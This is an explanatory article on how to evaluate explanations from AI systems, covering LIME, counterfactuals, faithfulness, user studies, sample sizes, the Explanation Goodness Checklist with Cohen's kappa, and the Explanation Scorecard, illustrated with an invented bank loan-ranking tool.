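# Measuring how good an AI system's explanations are: checklists, interviews, questionnaires, workload, answer time and accuracy

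## What it means for an explanation to be good

Explainable AI (XAI) covers AI systems, and methods that developers add to them, that give people reasons for a system's outputs or an account of how it works. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI Systems* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) defines an XAI system as a self-explanatory one that "describes the reasoning behind its decisions and predictions". Some models, such as short decision trees, need little added explanation because anyone can follow them from top to bottom. But a neural network may carry out millions of multiplications for a single prediction (Molnar, *Methods Overview*, 2025), and no human can trace them. For such models, developers usually produce the explanation afterwards with a separate method, and someone then has to check whether it is good.

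Suppose a bank has a tool that ranks loan applications for a credit officer. Next to each application, the tool lists the three features that most affected its ranking, such as income, existing debt and years in the current job. The officer reads the list and decides whether to accept the ranking.

### Three forms of explanation

Lists of weighted features like this one are a common form of explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that produces them for any classifier, meaning any model that sorts cases into classes. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as counting towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it. LIME makes many copies of the case with some features removed and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple weighted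 sum to those outputs, in which copies closer to the original count for more. The weights in that sum are the explanation, and a cap on the number of features keeps it short enough to read.

LIME can also explain a model's answer with a highlighted image. It divides a photograph into patches of similar pixels, works out which patches pushed the model towards its answer, and greys out the rest.

A third form, the counterfactual explanation, describes what would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. This explanation describes how the decision depends on facts about the applicant, but not how the model works internally. Many counterfactuals can be true of one decision, and Wachter and colleagues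 warn that the smallest change is not always the most helpful one to report. For example, the smallest change might be to the applicant's age, which the applicant can't control.

The best form of explanation depends on what the person wants to do. Wachter and colleagues name three aims: understanding a decision, contesting it, and getting a different one next time. The bank's three-feature list may help a rejected applicant understand the decision well enough but still leave them with no idea what to change.

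All of these examples are local explanations, which account for one decision. A global explanation describes how the whole system works, for instance as a set of rules that covers every application. Ribeiro and colleagues stress that a feature that matters a great deal overall may matter little in a particular case, and vice versa. Income might dominate the bank's rankings in general, while a single missed payment caused the rejection of the application on the officer's desk. People still generalise from local explanations. Mohseni and colleagues report research in which users built up a picture of the whole algorithm from individual cases.

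An explanation can be good even when the reason it reports is bad. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism, and got 94% of unseen posts right. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation was valuable because it gave people grounds to reject the model.

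### Goodness and satisfaction

The main instruments for measuring explanations come from work funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in connection with its explainable AI (XAI) programme. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) describes these instruments, and begins by distinguishing two judgements that people tend to confuse.

Explanation goodness, in this sense, is a judgement of the explanation itself, made before and apart from any use of it. The judges should be independent, which rules out the people who built the system. Explanation satisfaction is the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, which they can report only after working with it and its explanations. A bank could assess goodness by asking outside specialists to read printed explanations and say whether they are clear, and satisfaction by asking its own credit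 officer the same thing after a month with the tool.

Dodge and Burnett (2020), in *Position: We Can Measure XAI Explanations Better with Templates*, boil the difference down to three contrasts:

- **Context.** Satisfaction is relative to a task that the user is trying to do. Goodness is not.
- **Judge.** Users report satisfaction. Researchers assess goodness, ideally as dispassionate bystanders, though in practice the designers often do it themselves.
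- **Timing.** Satisfaction has to wait until the task is over. Researchers can assess goodness at any point, including before a single user has seen the system.

What users report about an explanation depends on the users as well as on the explanation. Dodge and Burnett illustrate this with a scientist who explains quantum computing well to a colleague and then repeats the same words to a child. Users also see very little of an AI system's behaviour. In one study by Dodge and Burnett's group, participants had time for 14 decisions by an AI agent in a two-hour session, while the agent had trained for 30,000 episodes.

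Independent judges can check much more than users can, because they can examine the template that generates the explanations. Dodge and Burnett describe a template from a tool that predicts reoffending. It supported the prediction "likely to reoffend" by counting similar people in the training data, but in one case it reported that only two of eight such people had reoffended, which contradicts the prediction. A user who sees a handful of cases may never come across such a contradiction, whereas a judge who generates explanations for the whole test set will find them all. But the judge has no unit for measuring how good an explanation is. If a designer rewrote the template to mention only the people who did reoffend, the contradiction would disappear, along with the evidence against the prediction. Dodge and Burnett think most people would call the new version worse, but they concede that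 nobody can calculate by how much.

The original proposal is also in some tension with itself. Hoffman and colleagues write that being an explanation "is not a property of statements, it is an interaction", since it depends on what the user knows and wants. If that is right, a judgment that an explanation is good can only be provisional. Judging goodness can rule out explanations that are visibly vague or muddled, which is worth doing before anyone spends money on a user study, but it can't establish that the rest will help anybody.

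Much of the literature uses these words less strictly. The page for XAITK's *Explanation Goodness Checklist*, part of a toolkit for XAI researchers, includes usefulness to the intended user as a criterion, even though goodness is supposed to be judged without the user. Hoffman and colleagues' later journal article, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), notes that another group's ten-item scale mixes goodness with satisfaction. Dodge and Burnett themselves class prediction tests under satisfaction, although these tests measure whether people predict correctly, not how they feel. Readers who see a claim about "goodness" should therefore check who judged the explanations, and whether they did so before or after use. "Quality" is the safer word for goodness in the broad, everyday sense.

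### From a good explanation to a good decision

The bank hopes that explanations will lead to better lending, not just to satisfied officers. Hoffman and colleagues modeled how this might happen. In their account, instruction in using the system first gives the user a rough mental model, meaning an understanding of how the system works and when it fails. Explanations that are good and satisfy the user then improve this mental model, which leads to appropriate trust in the system and better performance with it.

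They introduce this chain with the words "by hypothesis", and each link is best read as a prediction that could fail. *Measures for explainable AI* calls the diagram "deficient" as a psychological model and uses it to show where measurements are needed. A second diagram in the same article drops the fixed stages, because people trying to make sense of a complex system go back and forth, and some are not curious to begin with.

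An explanation can be judged good and still not satisfy the person using it. Outside judges may approve the bank's three-feature list as clear and precise, but the officer may want to know why one application ranks below another, and a list about one application doesn't answer that. Hoffman and colleagues measure goodness and satisfaction separately because they allow for this outcome.

The link from satisfaction to understanding seems weaker. People often overestimate how well they understand complicated systems, and *Measures for explainable AI* warns that someone can feel satisfied while their understanding is piecemeal or flawed. To test this link, a researcher could ask the officer to predict how the tool will rank some new applications and where it is likely to go wrong. Poor predictions from an officer who feels well informed would be evidence against the link.

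Next comes appropriate trust, which depends on how well the tool handles the kind of case at hand. An officer who has learned that the tool misjudges self-employed applicants ought to trust it less on those applications. So a general rise in trust after the bank adds explanations does not confirm the link, and might count against it. *Measures for explainable AI* also hypothesizes that users will rely on a system appropriately if they have had the chance to find out how, when and why it fails. A short demonstration on easy cases won't give them that chance.

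Finally, researchers can measure performance, which is whether the officer and the tool together make better lending decisions with the explanations than without them. Hoffman and colleagues say that researchers should also test the assumption that good performance proves a good mental model. They cite an older experiment in which people ran a simulated industrial process well but understood it poorly.

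### The vocabulary of measurement

To test whether two things are linked, a researcher needs a measure of each. A subjective measure records what a person says or judges. A researcher can score an objective measure without asking for the person's opinion of the explanation. For driving skill, drivers' ratings of themselves are a subjective measure, and the number of dents in their cars is an objective one. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of the field, makes the same distinction, treating questionnaires as subjective and records of clicks and of time spent on explanations as objective.

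Many studies use both objective and subjective measures. *Less or More* (2025) tested explanations of AI recommendations on very small devices. The researchers timed how long participants took to accept or dismiss a recommendation and asked them to rate their mental effort, trust and satisfaction. They asked about satisfaction with the recommendation and with its explanation separately, which was sensible because a user may like the advice but find the reasons useless. "Objective" describes how researchers obtained a number, and the number may still not mean much, since a long pause over an explanation could be interest or confusion.

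A Likert item is a statement that people rate on an ordered scale, usually with five or seven points, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), participants practised a task and then took a test, some with an AI agent's explanations and some without. The study used the item "I was satisfied with the AI agent's explanations" on a seven-point scale, and the researchers averaged the answers to related items into a single score.

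Reliability is how consistent a measure is across items, judges or occasions. Validity is how well it captures what the researcher wants to measure. Putting a tape measure around someone's head gives nearly the same figure every time, so it is reliable, but it is not a valid measure of intelligence. A measure can also look valid when it isn't. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of asking people how smart they are compared with the average person, which is clearly a question about intelligence, but the answers may be biased. Similarly, a satisfaction questionnaire can be an excellent measure of whether users feel they understand a system but a poor measure of whether they do.

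### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation could be clear, satisfying and useful but still misreport what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, from plausibility, how convincing people find it. An employer who rejects someone because of their accent but writes "not enough experience" has given a plausible but unfaithful explanation. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (2025) gives a similar example for a model, in which an explanation attributes the label "cat" to whiskers and a tail when the model relied on unrelated texture patterns.

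An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful to the model's reasoning may be the most dangerous kind. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending and its explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A more convincing explanation gives the judge less reason to look further.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings measure only plausibility, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Better user performance doesn't show that an explanation is faithful either. In Jacovi and Goldberg's fictional example, a system highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlighting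 had no connection with the model's reasoning.

Tests of faithfulness therefore examine the model. One test, erasure, removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the output changes. If the bank's developers blank out the three listed features and the application keeps its place in the ranking, they have reason to doubt the list. Lists from methods like LIME need this sort of check more than counterfactuals do because, as Molnar notes, these lists are a kind of model on top of the original model, whereas a counterfactual directly reflects the original model's raw predictions.

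No single test is decisive. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the existing tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions, so their results can vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will ever be perfectly faithful, and they call for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports graded results for language models that explain their own answers. Other models predicted what a language model would do, with and without its explanations. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, and for the best performers they corrected roughly a third of the predictions that had been wrong without them.

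## Choosing what to measure, with whom and against what

The choices researchers make before collecting data largely determine what a study of explanations can prove. Developers should first confirm that an explanation is faithful to the model, and then test it on people. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) reports that a group of 20 researchers took this view at a seminar on evaluating XAI at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science.

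### From the user's question to a claim

Hoffman and colleagues list ten questions that lead people to look for an explanation, and pair each with what the person wants. Someone who asks "How does it work?" wants a global explanation, someone who asks "What did it just do?" wants a local one, and someone who asks "What do I do if it gets it wrong?" wants to avoid mistakes. The bank's three-feature list does little to help with mistakes, and the bank won't find this out if it only asks officers whether the list is clear.

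Hoffman and colleagues word several of the goals as feelings, such as a "feeling of satisfaction" at having understood the system. Anyone who took that wording literally would measure satisfaction and never test understanding. It helps to write down the exact claim that the study should support, and then to pick the measure:

| Claim | Measure that can support it | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
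| The explanation is clear | Independent judges complete the Explanation Goodness Checklist, a short list of yes/no questions | The developers' own opinion |
| It satisfies users | Users fill in the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, an eight-item questionnaire, after working with the system | Judges' views of printed examples |
| Users understand the system | Users predict its outputs, or describe how it works and when it fails | Users' belief that they understand it |
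| It is easy to use | Users rate their workload on the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), and researchers time their answers | Short answer times alone, because users may be skipping the explanation |
| It improves decisions | Researchers compare the accuracy of decisions with and without the explanation | High accuracy with the explanation and nothing to compare it with |

To measure understanding, the Dagstuhl group recommends both asking users how well they understand the system and testing them. Comparing the two results can reveal users who overestimate their understanding and may therefore rely on the system too much.

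The group thought existing lists of criteria lean towards what a computer can calculate about an explanation and neglect effects on people, such as trust and mental effort. Speith, one of the speakers, had found nearly 250 properties proposed for evaluating explainable AI across 160 publications, many of them with overlapping or inconsistent names. Stumpf complained that many explainable AI studies never involve people, and Tintarev complained that researchers rarely repeat each other's studies.

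### Which qualities matter for which use

The Dagstuhl group started with the list of 12 explanation qualities in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, for which Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) surveyed opinions on how much each quality matters for different uses. Thirty-five XAI experts each considered one of five applications, including loan evaluation, and 32 crowd workers who owned financial assets considered an AI system that helps with personal investments. Both groups rated importance from one to five.

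Faithfulness had the highest average score overall, but the ranking changed with the explanation's use. For auditing a model, faithfulness scored 4.66 and completeness, meaning that the explanation covers everything the AI uses, scored 4.28. For supporting decisions, as the bank's tool does, completeness fell to 3.34. The highest-scoring quality for this use was showing how certain the AI is (4.31), followed by "translucence" (4.24), which means stating the explanation's limits. The bank's three-feature list does neither, so an officer can't tell from it whether the tool was nearly sure or close to guessing.

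The experts' ratings did not vary detectably between applications, but the survey had only about seven experts per application and could easily have missed a difference. The two groups also disagreed on some ratings. End users gave explanations tailored to their own needs an average of 3.88, while experts gave them 3.14. All of these ratings are opinions about imagined situations, so they can help a bank decide what to test, but they don't show that an explanation with the favoured qualities would lead to better lending.

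### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people at all

The choice of participants and task largely determines a study's cost. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) describe three settings in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*.

In an application-grounded evaluation, the system's real users do their real job, or a shortened version of it, such as diagnosing patients or deciding on loans. Experts' time is expensive and the experiments are hard to design well, but a good result is strong evidence because the study tests the system on the work it is meant to support.

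A human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task enough for lay people, who are cheaper and easier to find, but keeps its essence. They might choose the better of two explanations or predict the model's output. This method suits general questions, such as what kind of explanation people can follow under severe time pressure. It can't establish that officers will make better loans. Liao and colleagues cite research in which success on simplified tasks poorly predicted success on real ones.

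A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers calculate something, such as the number of features in a list, and treat it as a stand-in for the explanation's quality. This is the cheapest kind of evaluation, but a shorter list counts as a better explanation only if someone has shown that people do better with shorter lists. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this kind of evaluation is most appropriate when earlier human experiments have validated the stand-in. They also consider it suitable for methods that are not yet mature and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

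A bank could use all three in turn, discarding weak versions of the list by calculation, testing the rest on lay people, and asking its officers to test only the one or two that remain. But only about 20% of XAI evaluations included a user study, and about 5% tested real users on real tasks, according to reviews cited in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025).

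### A real task: scoring sleep recordings

Kraft and colleagues ran a study of that rarer kind, with eight professionals who score sleep recordings. Such specialists mark arousals by eye to help diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea. Arousals are brief disruptions of sleep visible in recordings of brain activity. The researchers gave the scorers an AI model that suggests where arousals begin. Each scorer spent about five and a half hours on the study and received €300. The researchers found it difficult to recruit scorers because many of the experts they approached feared that AI would take their jobs or did not want to give away their expertise.

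Every scorer worked under four conditions, in random order. They saw the model's suggestions with or without explanations, and either from the start or as a check after marking the recording alone. The explanations included the signals that most influenced a suggestion and the model's confidence in it.

The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of marked arousals that were real with the share of real arousals that the scorer found. A perfect score is 1. The F1 score depends on someone deciding which arousals are real, and the experts barely agreed. Their average Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two judges and corrects for chance, was about 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement.

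The researchers therefore used two answer keys. The first was the clinical annotations from the dataset used to train the model. Scorers averaged 0.42 against it when working alone and 0.56 after checking their work with the AI. The second was a consensus of the experts' unaided markings, against which they averaged 0.57 both times. The AI had moved the scorers closer to the standard it was trained on, which is an improvement only if that standard is right.

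Kraft and colleagues also report that explanations raised performance by about 30% when scorers used the AI as a check. That figure compares ratios of the scorers' F1 to the AI's own F1 on the same recording. The scorers' F1 itself differed less, averaging 0.59 with explanations and 0.52 without. When the AI helped from the start, their average F1 was lower with explanations (0.54) than without (0.58).

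A more serious problem is that each condition used a different patient's recording, the same one for all eight scorers. In the checking conditions, the AI scored 0.66 on the recording with explanations and 0.75 on the one without, and dividing by a smaller number gives a bigger ratio. No analysis of these data can fully separate the effect of the explanations from that of the recordings.

The scorers clearly preferred having explanations, rating the AI's usefulness at 9.0 out of 10 with them and 7.4 without. They also took much longer with them, partly because the protocol required scorers to engage with the explanations. The median time was 66 minutes with explanations and 38 without when checking, and 36 and 18 when the AI helped from the start. One enthusiastic scorer accepted most of the AI's suggestions and said it had marked 95% of arousals correctly. Judged against the consensus, this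 scorer had the smallest share of correct markings.

### What to compare the explanation with

Suppose the bank plans its own study (the numbers are invented). Each officer will decide on 20 past applications. The tool's ranking puts each application above or below the approval line, and it is right about 16 of the 20.

The answer key records whether each applicant repaid. This is firmer than expert opinion, but as Stumpf and colleagues point out, nobody knows whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The 20 applications must therefore all come from loans that the bank granted, so the study will reveal little about the kinds of applicant the bank used to turn away.

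The Dagstuhl group sketched a similar study, in which nurses decide who gets an available intensive care bed. The AI is also right 80% of the time, because the group thought a lower rate might bias participants against it. The nurses first decide alone, then see the AI's recommendation and decide again. The researchers report results separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. The bank would benefit from reporting its results this way too, because an explanation that makes officers agree with the tool more often will improve their decisions on the 16 good rankings and worsen them on the four bad ones.

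One group of officers should see the ranking with no explanation. Without that group, the bank could not separate the benefit of the list from the benefit of the tool. Testing the same officers before and after the bank adds the list wouldn't separate them either, because the officers might have improved with practice.

A difference between these two groups might not come from the content of the list. Officers who get a list have more to read, so they may slow down, or they may take the tool more seriously because it appears to give reasons. Almost any text might have these effects. The bank could test for this with a placebic explanation, which has the form of an explanation but carries no new information, such as "This application ranks 14th because 13 applications scored higher." If officers do as well with that sentence as with the three features, the content of the list isn't helping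 them.

The idea comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people at a university copying machine and asked to use it first. Some people heard only the request, some also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") and some heard an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). When the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, 60% agreed to the request alone, 93% agreed after the empty reason and 94% after the real one. When the experimenter had more pages, 24% agreed with or without the empty reason, compared with 42% after the real one.

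The 93% and 94% compliance rates came from groups of only 15 and 16 people. A blog post, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), counted 1,514 citations of the experiment and found several that mention it without scepticism. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) partially replicated the experiment. In its first study, of 82 people, compliance did depend on the kind of reason they heard.

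A placebic control is useful whether or not Langer and colleagues were right. If empty text has no effect on credit officers, the placebic group will perform like the group without explanations, and the bank can rule out one alternative account of its results. XAI researchers, including Shymanski and colleagues, have since run placebic experiments.

The bank could also test another kind of explanation, such as a counterfactual that gives the income at which the application would have passed. That comparison would help it choose between the two, but both might be worse than no explanation, so it still needs the group without explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest a tougher comparison, with an explanation written by a person. For the bank, that might be a senior officer's note on each application.

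### One condition per person or all of them

If every officer works under every condition, the bank can compare each officer's results across conditions. Some officers are much better judges of loans than others, and this design keeps those differences from obscuring the result. It also needs far fewer people, which matters when participants are scarce, as sleep scorers are.

The drawback is that one condition can affect the next. Officers learn and get tired, so the order of conditions has to vary from officer to officer. The batches of applications also have to rotate, so that each appears with explanations for some officers and without them for others. Kraft and colleagues varied the order but did not rotate the recordings.

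Randomizing the order of the conditions doesn't remove every order effect. An officer who has seen real reasons all morning will probably notice in the afternoon that the placebic ones contain no real information. So the bank is better off randomly assigning each officer to a single condition, as the Dagstuhl group planned to do with its nurses.

### How many people

A study with too few people will often miss a real effect. To work out how many people it needs, the bank must first decide on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose, for illustration, that officers get 14 of the 20 applications right on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much their scores vary) of 2. If the smallest improvement the bank cares about is one application, the study must be able to detect a difference of half a standard deviation.

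The remaining two values are conventional. With a 5% significance level, the study has a 5% chance of finding an effect when the explanation has none. With 80% power, it has an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the bank supposes.

At the 5% level, a difference between two groups counts as significant when it exceeds about 1.96 standard errors, the standard error being the typical size of the chance difference between the groups' averages. For 80% of studies to clear that bar, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it, which makes 2.8 in all. With n people in each group, the standard error is the standard deviation times √(2/n). Setting half a standard deviation equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives:

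n = 2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.5)² ≈ 63

The exact calculation adds one officer per group, because the bank also has to estimate the standard deviation from the study's data. The bank therefore needs 64 officers per group, or 192 across three groups, which see no explanation, a placebic explanation and the three-feature list respectively. Detecting a difference half as large would take roughly four times as many officers, or about 250 per group.

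If each officer worked under two conditions instead, and their two scores correlated at 0.5, the bank could detect the same difference with about 34 officers in total. A study with eight people, like the sleep study, has 80% power only for differences larger than one standard deviation.

The 5% also applies to each test separately. If the bank ran five independent tests, one for each claim in the table, it would have a 23% chance of at least one "significant" result even if the list had no effect on anything. Kraft and colleagues partly addressed this by naming performance and time as their primary objectives and treating the questionnaires as secondary. The bank should likewise choose its main measure in advance. Since it wants better lending, that measure should be the accuracy of its officers' decisions.

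## Judging explanations before users see them: the Explanation Goodness Checklist

Before running an expensive study with 192 credit officers, the bank can check whether the tool's explanations are vague by having a few outsiders read a sample and fill in the Explanation Goodness Checklist.

### The seven items

Hoffman and colleagues intended the checklist for developers to consult while they design explanations, and for independent judges to assess explanations that a system has already produced. The judge reads an explanation and answers yes or no to seven items. The right-hand column shows invented answers that a strict judge might give for the bank's three-feature list.

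| Item | Answer for the bank's list |
|---|---|
| The explanation helps the judge understand how the system works | No. It accounts for one ranking, not for the tool |
| It is satisfying | Yes |
| It is detailed enough | No. It names the features but not how much each one counted |
| It is complete enough | No. Other features also affected the ranking |
| It is actionable, meaning that it helps the judge know how to use the system | No. It gives no hint of when to overrule the ranking |
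| It lets the judge know how accurate or reliable the system is | No |
| It lets the judge know how trustworthy the system is | No |

A more generous judge could say yes to the items on detail and completeness, because how much is "enough" depends on the explanation's purpose. The list of reasons also scores badly because the checklist's wording suits global explanations better than local ones. Three items refer to how the software works, whereas the list explains only one ranking. The bank should decide before judging starts whether to keep this wording or substitute "why the tool ranked this application where it did". Otherwise two judges may disagree only because they read an item differently.

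Dodge and Burnett count eight questions in the checklist, but the 2018 report has seven, and *Measures for explainable AI* repeats those seven in 2023. Dodge and Burnett may have confused the checklist with the 2018 report's satisfaction scale, which has eight items.

The checklist has no pass mark and no rule for combining the answers. Adding up the yes answers would give a dull style and a missing accuracy figure equal weight, so reporting each item separately makes more sense.

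### Choosing judges and explanations

The judges can be XAI researchers or experts in the field where people will use the system, as long as they did not build the system. The two groups will probably notice different faults. A lending specialist might see that "account activity" could mean several things to an officer, while an XAI researcher might see that the list never shows how certain the tool is. Using one judge from each group will catch more problems but may lower agreement between them.

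The choice of explanations matters as much. If the developers choose them, they will tend to favor ones that read well. Even a random sample will consist mostly of routine applications that the tool ranked correctly, and explanations are more likely to fail on the others. Suppose the bank selects 40 explanations (the numbers are invented): 20 at random, 10 for applications that the tool is known to have misjudged, and 10 for unusual applicants, such as people with no credit history. Difficult cases make up a much larger share of this sample than of an officer's normal week, so the bank should report the results for each group separately and not present the overall share of yeses as typical of everyday use.

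Each judge then scores all 40 alone. If they talk first, the more confident judge may sway the other, and their agreement will no longer show whether the items mean the same thing to different people. The judges meet to discuss their differences only after the bank has calculated how far their scores agree.

### Calculating agreement

Suppose the two judges gave these answers to the item on detail (again, the numbers are invented):

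| | Judge B: yes | Judge B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge A: yes** | 24 | 4 | 28 |
| **Judge A: no** | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| **Total** | 28 | 12 | 40 |

They agree on 32 of the 40 explanations, or 0.80. But they would agree on many of them even if they answered at random. Each judge says yes 70% of the time, so by chance both would say yes to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the explanations and no to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. That makes a chance agreement of 0.58. Cohen's kappa is the agreement the judges achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved:

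kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These judges scored about halfway between the two. The estimate is also imprecise because there were only 40 explanations. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.23 to 0.82, so the bank can say little more than that the judges agree better than chance.

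Kappa can mislead when nearly all the answers are the same. Suppose both judges said yes to 34 explanations and no to two, and disagreed on four, with each judge saying yes to two of those. They would agree on 90%, which is more than before, but chance agreement would rise to 0.82 and kappa would fall to 0.44. If both judges said yes to everything, chance agreement would be 1 and the formula would divide zero by zero. This is another reason to include explanations that are likely to be bad, and to publish the full table alongside kappa.

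The table also helps to explain why the judges disagree. The eight disagreements split evenly, so neither judge is stricter overall. If Judge A had said yes and Judge B no in all eight, kappa would hardly change (to 0.55), but it would probably be because Judge B requires more detail to call it "enough". The judges could settle that by agreeing on a standard. An even split more likely means that they are looking at different things, and they would have to go through the eight explanations one by one.

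After the discussion, the bank can use the agreed answers to decide what to fix, but it should still report the kappa from the judges' original answers. If the judges found the wording unclear, the bank should rewrite the instructions and test them on new explanations.

### An evaluation with planted falsehoods

Two judges can agree and both be wrong, so Mamun (2021), in *Investigating the Impact of Online Human Collaboration in Explanation of AI Systems*, tested for this by mixing false statements in with the real ones. Mamun had built a website where people posted and discussed what they had noticed about an image classifier, so users, not an algorithm, wrote the explanations. The classifier labelled photographs of tools, each in ten versions, such as a sketch or a picture inside a leafy frame.

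Mamun split the posts into statements and assessed them on five criteria he chose from the literature on explanation goodness, rather than on the seven checklist items. Two raters independently judged the statements on four of the criteria, and the fifth was calculated with a formula.

| Criterion | What it covers | Result | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base | Whether the statement is fact or opinion | Both raters classed 61 of 77 as factual and 9 as opinion | 0.67 |
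| Correctness | Whether it is true of the classifier | Both judged 66 of 79 correct and 1 incorrect | 0.76 |
| Scope | Whether it covers one image or many | Both agreed that 48 of 79 covered several tools or several versions | 0.57 |
| Form | Which question it answers, such as "what" or "why" | Both classed 69 of 95 as "what" and 9 as "why" | 0.76 |
| Simplicity | How easy it is to read | Average reading level of about grade 6 in US schools | None |

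The kappa for correctness is weighted, so a disagreement between "correct" and "partially correct" counts less than one between "correct" and "incorrect". At least one rater chose "partially correct" for each of the 12 statements missing from that row.

The raters agreed on the form of 86 of the 95 statements, or 91%. But "what" statements were so common that chance alone would have produced about 60% agreement, which lowers kappa to 0.76. Mamun describes all the kappas as moderate.

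To test the raters, Mamun added 18 statements that were true of a different image classifier. Both raters called 11 of these incorrect, both called one correct, and at least one rater called each of the other six partially correct. Only one of the 79 real statements got "incorrect" from both raters, so they could clearly tell the two sets apart. But at least one rater accepted seven of the planted statements fully or in part, so some of the real statements they accepted may be wrong too. A few of the planted statements may also have been partly true of both classifiers.

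The bank could plant falsehoods in a similar way, by attaching the three features listed for one application to a different one. A judge who still finds the list satisfying and complete is reacting to its form. Mamun's raters could check statements against the classifier's results, because the statements mostly described what the classifier did, for instance that it tended to mislabel tools as plants when a leafy frame covered part of the picture. The bank's judges can't look up whether their list is correct, because it describes why the tool produced a ranking.

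The evaluation also showed that few of the statements explained why the classifier did anything, even though their writers had often filed them under "Why did it do that?" or "Why didn't it do x?". A developer could act on that finding before recruiting any users.

### Judging templates instead of single explanations

Mamun's raters could read every statement because there were fewer than a hundred. The bank's tool produces a new list for every application, so raters can check only a sample, and even 40 well-chosen lists may not include the worst one.

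Dodge and Burnett suggest judging the template, which is the fixed wording together with the calculations that fill its blanks. The reoffending template that cited two reoffenders out of eight also produced explanations that looked sounder, such as one for another person predicted to reoffend, where 93 of 151 matches had reoffended. A judge who saw only one of these explanations would get the wrong idea of the template.

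Dodge and Burnett therefore generated explanations for the whole test set and plotted, for each one, the share of matching people whose records agreed with the prediction. Explanations near 100% look convincing, those near 50% support neither answer, and those near 0% contradict the prediction they are meant to justify. The researchers had made the plot to compare a classifier trained on raw data with one trained on data processed to reduce bias, and happened to notice the contradictions.

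The contradictions arose because the template searched for similar people, while the classifier made its predictions by another method. In Dodge and Burnett's terms, the explanations lacked soundness, which requires everything in an explanation to be true of how the system works. The designer should look for more evidence when an explanation falls near 50% on the plot. If it falls near 0%, the designer has to work out why the contradiction exists, and more evidence may only make the contradiction more obvious.

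The bank's list could also contradict the ranking it is meant to explain. For example, the tool might list high income, low debt and ten years in the same job for an application ranked near the bottom. This can happen if the three heaviest features favour the applicant but a dozen lighter ones count against the applicant and together outweigh those three. If 3% of the tool's lists were like this (an invented figure), a judge who read 40 random lists would have a 30% chance of seeing none, and an officer who worked through 20 applications would have a 54% chance of seeing none. A short program could run the template on 5,000 past applications and find all 150 or so. The judges would then read some of them and decide whether the problem is acceptable for the bank.

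A program can only count the faults that someone has defined, so people still have to read explanations to find new kinds of fault. Templates also make it practical to assess more design choices. The reoffending tool could have shown the single most similar person, the ten most similar or everyone within a certain distance. The bank has to decide how many features to list, whether to show their weights and how to word them. Running a user study for each combination is impractical, and Dodge and Burnett suspect that many such decisions are never assessed.

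### The Explanation Scorecard

Unlike the checklist, the Explanation Scorecard classifies a system by the kind of material it gives users to help them work out how the AI behaves. It has seven levels, plus a null level for systems that offer nothing. The bank examples are invented.

| Level | What the user gets | Example for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Surface features | What the AI looked at | The three-feature list |
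| 2. Successes | Cases it got right | Past applications that it ranked well |
| 3. Failures | Cases it got wrong | Highly ranked applicants who did not repay |
| 4. AI reasoning | The rules by which it decides | "Debt above 40% of income lowers the ranking" |
| 5. Diagnosis of failures | Why it got cases wrong | "It underrates self-employed people because their income varies" |
| 6. Exploration | How the output would change if the case were different | The officer alters the income and sees the new ranking |
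| 7. Interactive adaptation | A chance to give feedback that improves the AI and its explanations | The officer marks a reason as unhelpful and the tool adjusts |

A system's level is the highest level of any material it includes, and it doesn't need to include anything from the levels below. A system that shows highlighted features, correct cases and decision rules is therefore at Level 4, even if it never shows a failure.

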